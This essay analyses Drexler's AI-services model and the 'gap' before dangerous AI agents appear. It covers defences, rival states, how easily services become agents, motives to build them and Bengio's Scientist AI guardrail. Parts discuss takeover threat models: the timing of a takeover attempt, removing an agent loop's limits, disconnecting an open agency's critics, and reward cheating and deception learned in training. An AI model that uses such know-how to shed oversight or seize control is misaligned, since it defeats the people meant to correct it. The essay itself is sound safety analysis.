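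Drexler also writes in section 31 that applying AI to AI research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders in a race, so the strengths may not be evenly matched. If the leader builds an agent, that agent might have a superpower for a while, even in a world full of services.

The same lead helps defenders if they are the ones ahead. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks that using the newest models to defend against attackers who have older ones can work to some extent in some cases. The value of such a lead depends on the pace of progress. To use invented figures again, if AI capability doubled every three months, defenders with a six-month lead would be four times as strong as their attackers. If it doubled every month, they would be 64 times as strong. Fast progress can therefore help defenders who need superior strength, but it doesn't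 give them more time to build.

Toner's main proposal is closer to Drexler's. Dangerous abilities appear first in a few expensive models and later in cheap ones that anyone can run. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", in which society can strengthen its defences, and she would lengthen it by delaying the spread of dangerous models and forecasting specific dangers sooner. But she applies the argument only to people misusing AI, not to AI systems taking over, and she is much less optimistic that adaptation would work against machines smarter than people.

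In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith combines time and strength in the idea of a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The systems may be agents or services, as long as they couldn't overcome those countermeasures.

Carlsmith's sweet spot is a range of AI capability. How long it lasts depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI progresses through it, so people can gain time by slowing AI progress. They can also widen the range, since better countermeasures raise the level of capability at which an AI system becomes dangerous.

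The gap ends with the first *dangerous* agent, and whether an agent is dangerous depends partly on the defences it meets. The simple inequality leaves this out. In the invented example, people who have installed 25% of the defence when the first agent appears do not meet the condition. But if that agent is weak, 25% may be enough to contain it. Early defences can therefore give people time to build later ones, as long as the defences improve faster than the agents do.

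Carlsmith warns that there may be no sweet spot, because AI systems might become able to disempower humanity before they are much use for defence. Or there may be one, but AI development might pass through it too quickly for it to matter. He also worries that the abilities useful for safety will arrive much later than those that automate AI research. In Drexler's terms, AI would then progress quickly towards an agent before the part of the gap that is useful to defenders had begun.

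### Preparation among rivals

Even before there is an SI-level agent, other people can oppose the preparation, and they may have the same services.

Peter McCluskey raised a version of this problem in *Drexler on AI Risk* (Bayesian Investor, 2019). He noted that much depends on responsible organisations developing comprehensive services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI, which he found plausible but called one of the weakest parts of the analysis. This lead matters for Dai's objection because a reckless client can't order an agent from services he can't access. If responsible organisations controlled the most dangerous services, they could keep the gap open for as long as their lead lasted. McCluskey noted that Drexler weakens the case for a long lead by arguing that existing supercomputers already have about as much raw computing power as a human brain. If so, a wider variety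 of groups might be able to build powerful AI.

The lead over a rival state may be short. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that adversaries, especially nation-states, need a matter of months to match the most advanced AI. A government that needed 30 months to build its defences would then spend most of that time alongside a rival with similar services.

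The rival has reasons to interfere. Drexler's surveillance would have to limit what every untrusted actor could physically do, including foreign armies and weapons laboratories. Defences strong enough to stop a superintelligent agent might also stop a nuclear missile, and a state that depends on its missiles for deterrence could see those defences as preparation for an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond more mildly, by sabotaging any state's bid for dominance through AI.

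In section 32.7, Drexler raises this danger as an objection to a different plan, in which an AGI agent with human values takes control of the world. He argues that taking control would be difficult without provoking "effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors". The same objection applies to his own plan if a single state carries it out. He requires the security services to be impartial to avoid this problem, but in 2019 he left open how rival states would come to trust those services.

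He has since tried to fill this hole in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, which proposes that rivals deploy defences together and verify each other's compliance. He expects defensive weapons to win through numbers, without assuming they will be better than offensive ones. AI-driven manufacturing could produce them on an enormous scale, while verification would prevent anyone from doing the same with offensive weapons. This advantage depends on the agreement, because without it two rivals with equally good factories could both mass-produce whatever weapons they liked.

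In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler illustrates the choice that two such states face with a table of stylised payoffs. Each pair below gives the first state's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second state cooperates | Second state seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| First state cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| First state seeks domination | 100, −100 | uncertain: 100 or −100 each |

Drexler writes that informed and rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate, but his numbers don't quite support this. If the second state is certain to cooperate, the first gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination. If the second state seeks domination, the first is certain to lose 100 by cooperating and has at least some chance of winning by seeking domination too. Seeking domination gives the first state a better result in both cases, so the game is a prisoner's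 dilemma, and trust alone doesn't make cooperation the rational choice. The gain from dominating a cooperative state is only five points, though, and a small penalty or a chance of failure would remove it.

Working defences would remove it. Once both sides have them, an attempt at domination fails, and the cells worth 100 to one side and −100 to the other drop out of the table. The arrangement can't sustain itself until then, so the states still depend on the gap to get through the construction period. They also need time to negotiate and set up verification, which adds to P. If this took nine months in the invented example, preparation would take 39 months instead of 30, and a 12-month gap would yield nothing.

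Drexler thinks the pressure for an agreement will build as both sides realise that neither can be confident of winning. He expects a "late pivot" in which they turn their arms industries to defence once the risks become obvious, and he doesn't ask them to stop competing before then. This is politically more realistic than asking for cooperation today, but waiting uses up time. States that raced for the first nine months of a 12-month gap would have three months left for everything else.

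His answer is to do as much as possible in advance. Analysts can study defensive systems and verification methods now, and officials from rival states can discuss them informally before their governments are willing to change policy. In the example, if people had finished the negotiations and the design before SI-level services arrived, a 12-month gap would be enough to install half of the defence. The negotiations could well begin that early, but the design contest that Drexler described in 2019 could not finish by then, because it requires superintelligent services on both teams.

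## How hard it is to turn services into an agent

The length of the gap depends partly on how much work it takes to build an agent once the services exist. Drexler concedes in section 12.10 of his 2019 report that services would "lower barriers to the development of AGI", and he makes the same point about superintelligent-level agents in section 29.4. He doesn't estimate how long building the agent would take.

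The gap has two parts:

A − S = W + C.

W is the wait before somebody with access to the services starts building an agent. C, the conversion time, is how long they then need to build one that works. Wei Dai objects that people would assemble an agent as soon as they could, which would make both W and C close to zero. W depends mostly on people's motives and on who controls the services, while C depends on the technology.

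In the LessWrong discussion of Drexler's report, Peter McCluskey doubted that random people could assemble an agent from publicly available services. His example combined a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover, but included no component to decide what to do with them. The combination didn't sound dangerous to him, though he had looked for risks for only a few minutes and wanted a more convincing argument than his failure to find any.

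### A component that coordinates the rest

Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on CAIS* that this missing component would itself be much like an agent. He imagines an overseer that developers train to combine services for any task a client brings. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability. It would probably also need arbitrarily long training episodes (complete attempts at a task), because it has to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use the services to pursue them. The services would give it plenty of power, since the approach assumes that some combination of them performs well on most complex tasks.

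If Ngo is right, C is close to zero, because comprehensive services have to include coordination. Anyone who built them all would already have built the agent-like part.

Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself from bounded services. There is some support for this in section 38 of Drexler's report, where he argues that managing specialists takes different knowledge from doing their work. For example, coordinating the design and operation of a chemical plant has only limited overlap with organic chemistry or financial management.

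Section 39 describes a way to match tasks to services without any planning. Developers would represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers, or vector, and train the system so that a task's vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the services that do it well. A common measure of the match is the cosine similarity,

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|),

where q stands for the task and k for the service. It is close to 1 for a good match and usually close to 0 for two unrelated vectors. The search can be very fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that found the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor.

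Vector matching works well for a request to translate a contract, where the right service can do the whole job. But to build a hospital, somebody has to break the project into thousands of jobs, put them in order and change the order when a supplier goes bankrupt. Vector matching can find an expert for each job only after something has worked out what the jobs are.

Drexler could assign that work to more bounded services. One might draft the list of jobs, another compare progress with the plan every morning, and a third propose changes for a person to approve. No single service would then need to run for the three years the hospital takes. The plan would stay in the project's files, where people could read it.

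Ngo says the real disagreement would then be about whether an overseer divided this way can compete with an undivided one. He objects to the model in general on similar grounds, arguing that powerful services are hard to make individually safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

Dividing the overseer also doesn't stop the whole arrangement from pursuing a long-term goal. If the goal in the files is "maximise the company's profits" and the morning service always finds another job to do, the work never ends, even though each service finishes its part in minutes. The division makes it easier for people to see what is going on and intervene, but it does little to delay a client who wants an agent and doesn't want to intervene.

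### Joint training against separate parts

Ngo and Rohin Shah both expect systems trained end to end to outperform systems assembled from separate parts. In end-to-end training, developers adjust every part of the system at once to improve the final result. Ngo says this works because people aren't clever enough to know what the best internal structures look like. The services model, however, needs modules whose jobs people know. Otherwise, he says, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, even though the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

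In a later essay, *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo uses brains to illustrate the advantage of joint training. He thinks a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together, because evolution would have shaped the parts of the large brain to work with one another. But joint training also makes a system less flexible, just as a brain is far harder to reorganise than a committee.

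Drexler thinks the supposed advantage of a single agent is part of the illusion of simplicity he describes in section 13. In section 17, he says a general system might offer both witty conversation and skilful driving, but he finds it implausible that developers would do best to train one undivided network for both. He adds that a system trained only on roads may have a poor model of children chasing balls, since this is rare on roads and common on playgrounds. It would do better to use a component that had learned about people in many settings.

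The playground example shows that knowledge from one job helps with another. In 2019 Drexler took this as a reason for many systems to share specialised components. It is at least as good a reason to train one large network on everything, as developers later did with foundation models.

A study of machine translation that Drexler cites in section 38 also offers support for both sides. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built a translation system around thousands of small neural networks called experts. A managing component selected several experts for each fragment of a sentence, so most stayed idle at any moment. This let the team increase the model's capacity by a factor of 1,000. The experts all started with the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

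Drexler concludes that even a seemingly indivisible task leads a system to divide its labour, and the result supports him on that. But the researchers trained the experts and the managing component together, and nobody assigned the experts' specialities, which Drexler himself calls peculiar. Although the system was modular, a safety engineer could not have tested its modules one by one against a known specification.

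Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a language service whose output goes to a translator, several text classifiers and a program that corrects typing errors. Each of these could send its errors back to the language service, which could use them to improve. The services would still be separate, but training would fit them to one another. Shah broadly agreed, and thought the main drawback would be that people would find it harder to understand what passed between the services as they adapted to each other.

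Integrated systems can be better without C being short. Suppose somebody has a set of services and wants to build an agent that outperforms them. If loosely connected parts work about as well as an integrated system, the builder can use the services as they are, but the agent will be no stronger than the services around it. If integration brings a large advantage, the builder has to train the parts together, which takes computing power, data and time.

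A group of existing services may also be hard to retrain for a new purpose, even if every service is excellent. Ngo describes how this can happen when developers try to improve a group of separately trained AIs through the group's overall score. When one AI begins to learn a new skill, it disrupts the others and the score falls, so that AI learns to stop trying.

If integrated systems work better than separate services combined, there is more reason to fear a finished agent, but also reason to think that someone with few resources would need longer to make one. They would not need that extra time if a company had already done the joint training for commercial reasons and sold access to the result.

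### How far ahead a trained system looks

Shah's own argument for a delay in 2019 was that training methods optimise over a limited period. In reinforcement learning, the developers score a system over an episode of T steps and adjust it to increase

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where each r is the reward at one step. Whatever happens after step T adds nothing to the score, so training gives the system no reason to prepare for it. In an exchange with Ngo, Shah said the hope was that no system could seize a lot of resources and make productive use of them before its time ran out.

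Whether that hope is realistic depends on T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system does one unit of work a day. It can also spend two days acquiring extra computers, which make it 20% faster afterwards. Over T days it does T units of work without the computers and 1.2 × (T − 2) units with them. The computers are worth acquiring if

1.2 × (T − 2) > T,

which is true when T is more than 12 days. In a week, the system does seven units without the computers and only six with them. In a month of 30 days it does 30 units without them and 33.6 with them. Both tasks are bounded, but only the longer one rewards the acquisition of resources.

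Shah now leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that developers might do reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". If such training went wrong, he would expect the system to learn to get a high score by the end of that period, cheating if necessary. A plan to take over the world needs a much longer-term goal. He added that deceptive habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, but doesn't regard it as the default prediction.

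His 2019 argument is therefore still somewhat persuasive about which goals training is likely to produce by accident, but less so as a reason why nobody could build a long-running agent on purpose. A person who wants an agent that makes money indefinitely can supply the goal. The system only has to be competent at pursuing it, and it can run for much longer than any of its training episodes. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its long-running models may act over days or even weeks.

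Shah described one way this could happen in his summary of Drexler's report. A trained system with access to an external memory could run its own planning process, separate from the procedure that trained it. It might work for almost two years in a hundred one-week stretches, ending each week by writing down what it has done and what remains, and starting the next by reading its notes.

A long chain of episodes fails easily, however. If each week goes well with probability p and the system can't repair its mistakes, the whole chain succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰:

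| Chance that one week goes well | Chance that 100 weeks in a row go well |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Systems that notice and correct their own errors can do much better than this. The table still shows why an agent might do a week's work impressively and fail at anything that takes two years. It also suggests that the obstacle will shrink steadily, without the conceptual breakthrough that Drexler's 2019 case for a delay assumed was necessary. Customers want services that finish long jobs without errors, and building those services also makes long-running agents more reliable.

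Ngo expected the horizon to become a problem in a different way. He noted that many researchers hoped to reach superhuman AGI by training agents through free interaction with simulated worlds, as evolution trained humans. Agents trained this way would not be bounded in Drexler's sense, even if people used them as services. Drexler was somewhat reassured in his 2023 review because language models had acquired a great deal of human-like knowledge with little or no learning through action, so developers could add narrower reinforcement learning for particular tasks. This is an advantage over Ngo's scenario, but it shrinks as developers extend those tasks from minutes to weeks.

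### From a plan to an action

In section 27 of his report, Drexler expects some services to write strategic plans and suggest excellent options, which senior human decision makers then choose among. He sees pressure to give AI systems direct control of fast tactical decisions, such as steering a missile, but not of strategic decisions, where people usually have time to think.

In the LessWrong discussion, Dai assumed that a planner of this kind would be one component of a hastily built agent. He asked what would happen if somebody requested a plan to cure cancer. The planner would only produce the plan, but the plan could include deceiving anyone who might interfere, or even killing everybody. A person who read it could reject it. But someone in a hurry to build an agent might remove the part that makes plans suitable for human readers and have the planner write instructions for machines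 to carry out directly.

Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. He thought this should be easier to deal with, because a user can ask the planner to interpret a request sensibly and people can inspect the plan. He admitted he couldn't really say why the difference felt so important to him.

The same question came up in late 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hosted a series of debates. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the last log in the series, begins by summarizing the debate between Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Ngo had suggested that people might build general AI systems that state a plan for reaching a goal without carrying it out. Yudkowsky thinks this removes little of the danger, because most of the danger comes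 from searching for a plan that works.

He argues, roughly, that a plan to achieve something very difficult has to provide ways round likely obstacles, including human objections. A search that selects plans for success will favour those that overcome objections, unless somebody knows how to specify a search that doesn't. If people then follow a plan they can't fully understand, they carry out the actions an agent would have taken itself.

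This would make the conversion time irrelevant for the most powerful planners, which would be dangerous as soon as they arrived. It would also undermine Drexler's defensive programme, which needs superintelligent services to plan against superintelligent attackers. Drexler's answer is to have several systems propose plans and others look for flaws in them, with penalties for side effects. This could work well for plans whose effects the critics can predict, but Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to the plans that are hardest to check.

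With a language model, the step from planning to acting takes very little engineering. Programmers usually take it by putting the model inside a loop:

1. An ordinary program sends the model a text containing the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces more text, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to search the web or run a command.
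3. The program reads the request, checks it against any rules that the programmer has set, and carries it out.
4. The program adds the result to the record.
5. The program sends the longer record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the budget runs out.

Suppose the goal is to fix a software bug. The model first outputs a command for the program to run the software's tests, and the results show which one fails. It then outputs commands to read the relevant file, change it and run the tests again. If they still fail, the error message is now part of the record, and the model can try something else.

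Each call to the model is a bounded service that takes in text, returns text and stops. The continuing activity comes from the loop, which a competent programmer can write in an afternoon. Most of the limits are also in the loop, so a programmer needs to change only a few lines to remove the budget, make the program ignore final answers and set an open-ended goal in the first step.

Of Drexler's four traits, the model supplies generality, the loop supplies autonomy, and the person who writes the goal can make it open-ended. The fourth, self-modification, requires more because the model inside the loop stays the same, although its notes can change what it does. The builder would have to give it tools for training a successor and permission to put the successor in its place. In a world with comprehensive services, AI development would be one of the available tools.

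A loop around a weak model produces a weak agent, which soon repeats itself or pursues a mistake. It is still difficult to make a model that chooses the next step well hundreds or thousands of times in a row. The loop makes C short only once such a model exists.

### What foundation models changed

In 2019 an agent builder would have had to find or create a model with that kind of general competence. Foundation models made it a commercial product. Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that foundation models were the main thing missing from Drexler's report. He had read the report as describing a future in which developers train a new model for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and automation spreads gradually through the economy. Training a separate model for each task would be very wasteful once training becomes expensive, because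 each model would have to relearn much of the same material.

Barnett gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately. Now suppose instead that developers can spend $999 billion once on a general model and then adapt it to any task for $1 billion. In trillions of dollars, the cost of automating N tasks is

separate models: N

one general model: 0.999 + 0.001 × N.

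A separate model for each task and a single general model both cost $1 trillion for the first task. For a thousand tasks, the separate models cost $1,000 trillion in total, while the general model costs just under $2 trillion.

The order of events changes too. If the world spends $1 trillion a year, it automates one task in the first year, whether it uses separate models or a general one. By the end of the second year, it has automated two tasks with separate models, or 1,001 with a general model. Barnett describes this jump as one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Robin Hanson predicted.

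Barnett's example is about services, and he doesn't claim that a single agent will take over the world, but his reasoning could also apply to agents. If developers can adapt the general model to run long projects autonomously, as they would for any other task, they can build an agent for another $1 billion without a separate research programme. C then falls from the time it takes to build general competence to the time it takes to adapt it. But if autonomy needs years of extra work on reliability, we can infer little from the example about when agents will arrive.

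The lump is also less sudden in reality than in the example. Barnett points out that generality increases by degrees, since GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general still. He estimated that a model needs five to ten orders of magnitude more training computation to automate almost everything humans do than to automate a few valuable tasks. If training computation grew tenfold every year, the transition would take five to ten years. Services would become more capable throughout that period, and so would any agents people made from the same models.

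Specialised services also persist. A general model is expensive to run, so developers have reason to compress it for a particular job. Barnett expects a translation service to need far less computing power than an AI chief executive, which benefits from generality. Someone building an agent would have little use for the small translator, but would find the large model it was compressed from very useful.

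In his 2023 review, Drexler found some support for the services model in foundation models, because their generality makes it easier to create specialists. But he also made two concessions that point towards a shorter C. He wrote that general agents may be more accessible than he had thought, and that his argument from complexity is significantly, though not decisively, weaker.

The size of the second concession seems about right. In 2019 the builder of an agent had to combine vision, language, planning and programming. A foundation model already combines many of these abilities. Some of the complexity remains, because an agent that runs a factory still needs sensors, machines, records and ways to recover from failures. But a company that offers factory management as a service needs all of these too, so the remaining complexity can't delay the agent without also delaying the service.

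Drexler later added a worry that the 2019 report didn't contain. A language model has no goals of its own after its initial training on text, but it can play many characters. Depending on the prompt, it may act as a system that pursues a bounded goal or propose a plan for conquering the world. Drexler writes that playing such a role amounts to becoming such a system. If so, someone who wants a dangerous agent may not need to train new goals into a model.

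Drexler's alternative is the *open agency*, which he developed in 2023 as an update of the services model. Some models propose plans and others criticise them. The critics have different training or instructions and keep no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it hard for them to collude with the proposers. People choose among the surviving proposals, and task-focused agents carry out the parts of the chosen plan. The organisation can pursue large projects in this way while its reasoning passes through documents that people can read. Its roles are fairly stable, whereas the 2019 report described a looser arrangement in which tasks went to whichever services suited them.

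Drexler argues that a powerful unitary agent is riskier and more difficult to build than an equally capable open agency. The greater risk is plausible, since an open agency has more places where someone can notice a problem. The claim about difficulty is harder to accept, because one model in a loop needs fewer parts than a set of proposers, critics and supervisors. One reply to Drexler's review added that a single system can respond faster and more coherently in a conflict because it keeps all the relevant information in one place. Drexler could answer that people can approve a strategy in advance and let AI systems handle the rapid responses. This would reduce the delay but also leave more of the decisions to the AI systems.

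C is also very short for anyone who controls an open agency. The models that propose plans and the agents that carry them out are already in place. The owner can turn them into a single agent by disconnecting the critics, no longer asking people to choose, and sending proposals straight to the agents that execute them, which takes less work than building the open agency did.

The remaining protection is control over access. Dai worried in 2019 that access would be hard to control in a world of services, because the services that make the system safe might sit near the top, while anyone could reach the more basic ones underneath. Foundation models make control somewhat easier. Barnett expects only a few companies to supply the best ones, since training is so expensive and a company whose models use a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have practically no customers. These few companies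 can refuse a client who asks for an unsafe agent, but they also have everything they need to build one themselves.

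## Who would build an agent early, and who would hold back

A programmer who could build an agent in an afternoon may still choose not to. Once the services exist, the gap lasts at least as long as everybody with access to them holds back. This wait before somebody starts building is W. In section 12 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" because services can deliver whatever an agent could. But at the end of the section, he says he expects somebody to build one anyway unless others actively prevent it.

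### What an agent would add

Drexler thinks that economic and military competition create no demand for AGI agents as such. A company that wants a spacecraft design doesn't care whether one mind or a thousand services produced it, and the same goes for an army that wants to disarm its opponent. An owner who puts every ability inside one system would also lose the independent checks that separate services can provide on each other's work.

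In section 28, Drexler responds to other researchers' warning that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He argues that nobody would hand over all of cancer research as a single task. Some systems would develop techniques, others would plan experiments or compare funding proposals, and people would oversee clinical trials because the law requires it. He reasons that if developers give up so little by working safely, unsafe development is best viewed as "a bad-actor risk".

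Both of Drexler's positions can be true, because people also act for reasons that aren't compelling. In 2019 he mentioned two such reasons, scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations. In his 2023 review he added inertia, bragging rights and a habit of picturing AI in human form, and said that none of these justified increasing existential risk. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo similarly expects researchers to favour a single agent even if another approach is equally good, because humans think in terms of individuals with goals.

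If Drexler is right about the value of agents, few groups will want to build one. But the wait ends when the first group decides to build, so its length also depends on how many groups have the means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group with the means has an independent 1% chance of deciding to build each month. The average wait is 100 months with one such group, about 20 months with five, and about two and a half months with fifty.

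### Whether agents outperform tools

Some people think agents do offer compelling value. One is Gwern Branwen, whose essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky described software that works out which action would score best by some measure. A tool shows the user that action, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent carries it out. He thought that very capable AI could remain a tool and be far safer as a result.

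Gwern thinks agents will beat tools on both intelligence and economics. He argues that agents will be more intelligent because choosing actions also helps a system learn and compute. A neural network does better if it can spend most of its computation on the relevant part of an image, or pick the examples from which it will learn most. A medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always restrict itself to answering questions. Given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well.

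In the discussion of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah responded to this argument by saying that separate services could improve the whole collection without turning it into an AGI agent. One service could select training data while another designed networks. But Shah agreed with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

Shah's reply rebuts most of Gwern's examples. A trial that stops early has an end, and a network that decides where to look in an image finishes within a fraction of a second. Such choices within a bounded job give developers a reason to build systems that decide more for themselves, the second of Drexler's four traits, but no reason to give those systems open-ended goals. The proof also covers only performance on the task, while a buyer has to consider accidents too. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters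 may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there".

### Slow people in fast systems

Gwern's economic argument is harder to answer. People limit the speed of any process they stay in, including AI research, and removing them saves a larger share of the time as the software improves. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of AI work and five hours of human approval. Removing the approval saves less than 5% of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, removing the approval cuts the project from six hours to one. Firms are therefore most tempted to remove people from the process once AI services are far better than people, which is when the gap begins.

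People may also stop improving on what the AI can do alone. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Ngo argues that when a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or another's way of carrying it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. He expects companies to merge their narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

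Drexler replies in section 27 that leaders will keep strategic choices for themselves and let services suggest options. A leader in a hurry can scan the list and make a "quick, gut choice". Leaders can also approve a fast response in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, took years to write but provides for immediate retaliation. Handing over the final choice would therefore gain a leader little speed and add risk.

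This is convincing for a head of government, whose job is to hold power, but less so for Ngo's executive. Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", for example after losing the trust of more powerful people. A company's board can dismiss an executive it no longer trusts, and may well do so if competitors decide six times faster.

A leader can also keep the authority to decide but stop using it. Gwern mentions signs that the pace of American drone operations was turning human overseers into rubber stamps. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes the most effective use of everything its owner controls, including the AI system that wrote the plan. When a leader asks such a system for the best options, its top recommendation may therefore be to let it run things.

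Rivalry adds to the pressure. A participant in the discussion of Drexler's 2023 review argued that a state gains an advantage by automating slightly more of its armed forces than its enemy does, so even a state with no wish to attack would want to be able to match any rival, up to full automation. Another participant answered that officers would prefer a swarm of cheap, mass-produced drones to the cleverest possible robot. Both could be right, because the swarm would still need a commander, and a state might automate that role too.

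### Money without supervision

Drexler's example of a dangerous agent is one that maximises money, and he expects such systems to present "particularly difficult problems". Another commenter replying to his 2023 review argued that services can do everything the productive economy needs, but that some people would still want such an agent because they want more dollars in their bank account with little or no supervision. Gwern makes the same point about investors, who want a "money pump" more than excellent advice about shares.

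A service could come close to this, for example by trading for a month within a fixed budget, then stopping to ask whether to continue. An open-ended agent saves its owner only the trouble of answering, but that small gain can be enough for someone who would bear little of the harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an owner worth $50 million saves $10,000 worth of time, and that the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $1 billion. The owner can't lose more than $50 million, so the expected cost to the owner is at most $5,000, and building the agent pays. Making owners liable for the damage wouldn't change this, because they can't pay out more than they have.

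So Drexler may be right that agents offer society nothing compelling, and an ordinary investor, with no malice at all, may still want one.

### Why the gap can shorten itself

The motive Wei Dai gives for building an agent early is the chance to take over the world before its defences are ready. Unlike curiosity or profit, this motive depends on the gap between the arrival of AI services and that of AGI agents.

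In the invented example used earlier, people spend six months designing a defence and then install it evenly over 24 months, finishing in month 30. Suppose that a would-be conqueror's agent improves steadily too, so that in an undefended world an attempt in month *t* would succeed with probability *t*/30. If the installed share of the defence reduces that chance proportionally, then from month 6 to month 30 the attempt succeeds with probability

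(*t* / 30) × (30 − *t*) / 24.

The last column below shows what happens if people install the defence twice as fast and finish in month 18.

| Month of the attempt | No defence | Defence finished in month 30 | Defence finished in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 30% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| 15 | 50% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| 24 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without any defence, the conqueror does best to wait until month 30, when success is certain. With the defence programme, the best time to act is month 15, and the chance of success is 31.3%. With the faster programme, the best time is month 9, and the chance is 22.5%. So a shorter gap can be safer if it is short because the defenders are quick.

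Competition between conquerors shortens the gap further. Someone who expects a rival to act in month 15 would rather act in month 14, which lowers the chance of success only from 31.3% to 31.1%. The rival can work this out and choose month 13. Because each step lowers the chance of success so little, the first attempt may come well before the month either would have chosen alone.

The consequences of failure could prevent this. If failing would be as bad for the conqueror as winning would be good, an attempt is worth making only when it is more likely to succeed than fail. In the example, that is not true in any month once there is a defence programme. Dai's objection is therefore strongest if an attempt takes few resources, is secret or is easy to disown, or if the person making it badly overestimates the agent. Defenders can lengthen the gap by making attempts easier to trace, even before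 most physical defences are in place.

### An AI system without goals

Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who won the 2018 Turing Award, want to hold back from building agents at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI as a safer alternative. It would help human researchers and act as a guardrail against agents that people build despite the risks. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it, hopes it will understand the world without having any "preference over how the world unfolds".

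The design, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, has three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training text to separate what people said from what is true. If a newspaper prints that a bridge is safe, the dataset records that the newspaper made this claim on a certain date. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts.
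2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all the evidence in the dataset. "The bridge is safe" is now a hypothesis that might explain what the newspaper printed. For hard questions, a second component proposes intermediate steps, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one.
3. A guardrail decides whether to release an answer or carry out an action.

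Today's chatbots learn by imitating human writers, who have drives such as self-preservation, and then by being rewarded for answers people like. Bengio and colleagues think both kinds of training can produce goals nobody intended. The training process they propose never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. Their Predictor can forecast how an answer would change the world, but its training doesn't favor one change over another.

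The guardrail compares two forecasts of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if

logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≥ α,

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and α is a limit chosen by the designers. Suppose that an answer would raise the chance of a disaster from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The difference is about 0.69, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 blocks it. An answer that raises the chance by only a tenth scores about 0.1 and passes. Ten such answers in a row would multiply the danger by 2.6, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment needs some further way to control this build-up.

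Their central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar training score. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The case for a small R is that a disaster would require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

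The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real mistakes may be far from independent. One false belief about what harms vulnerable people could produce the same misjudgement thousands of times. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among systems with similar scores. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim.

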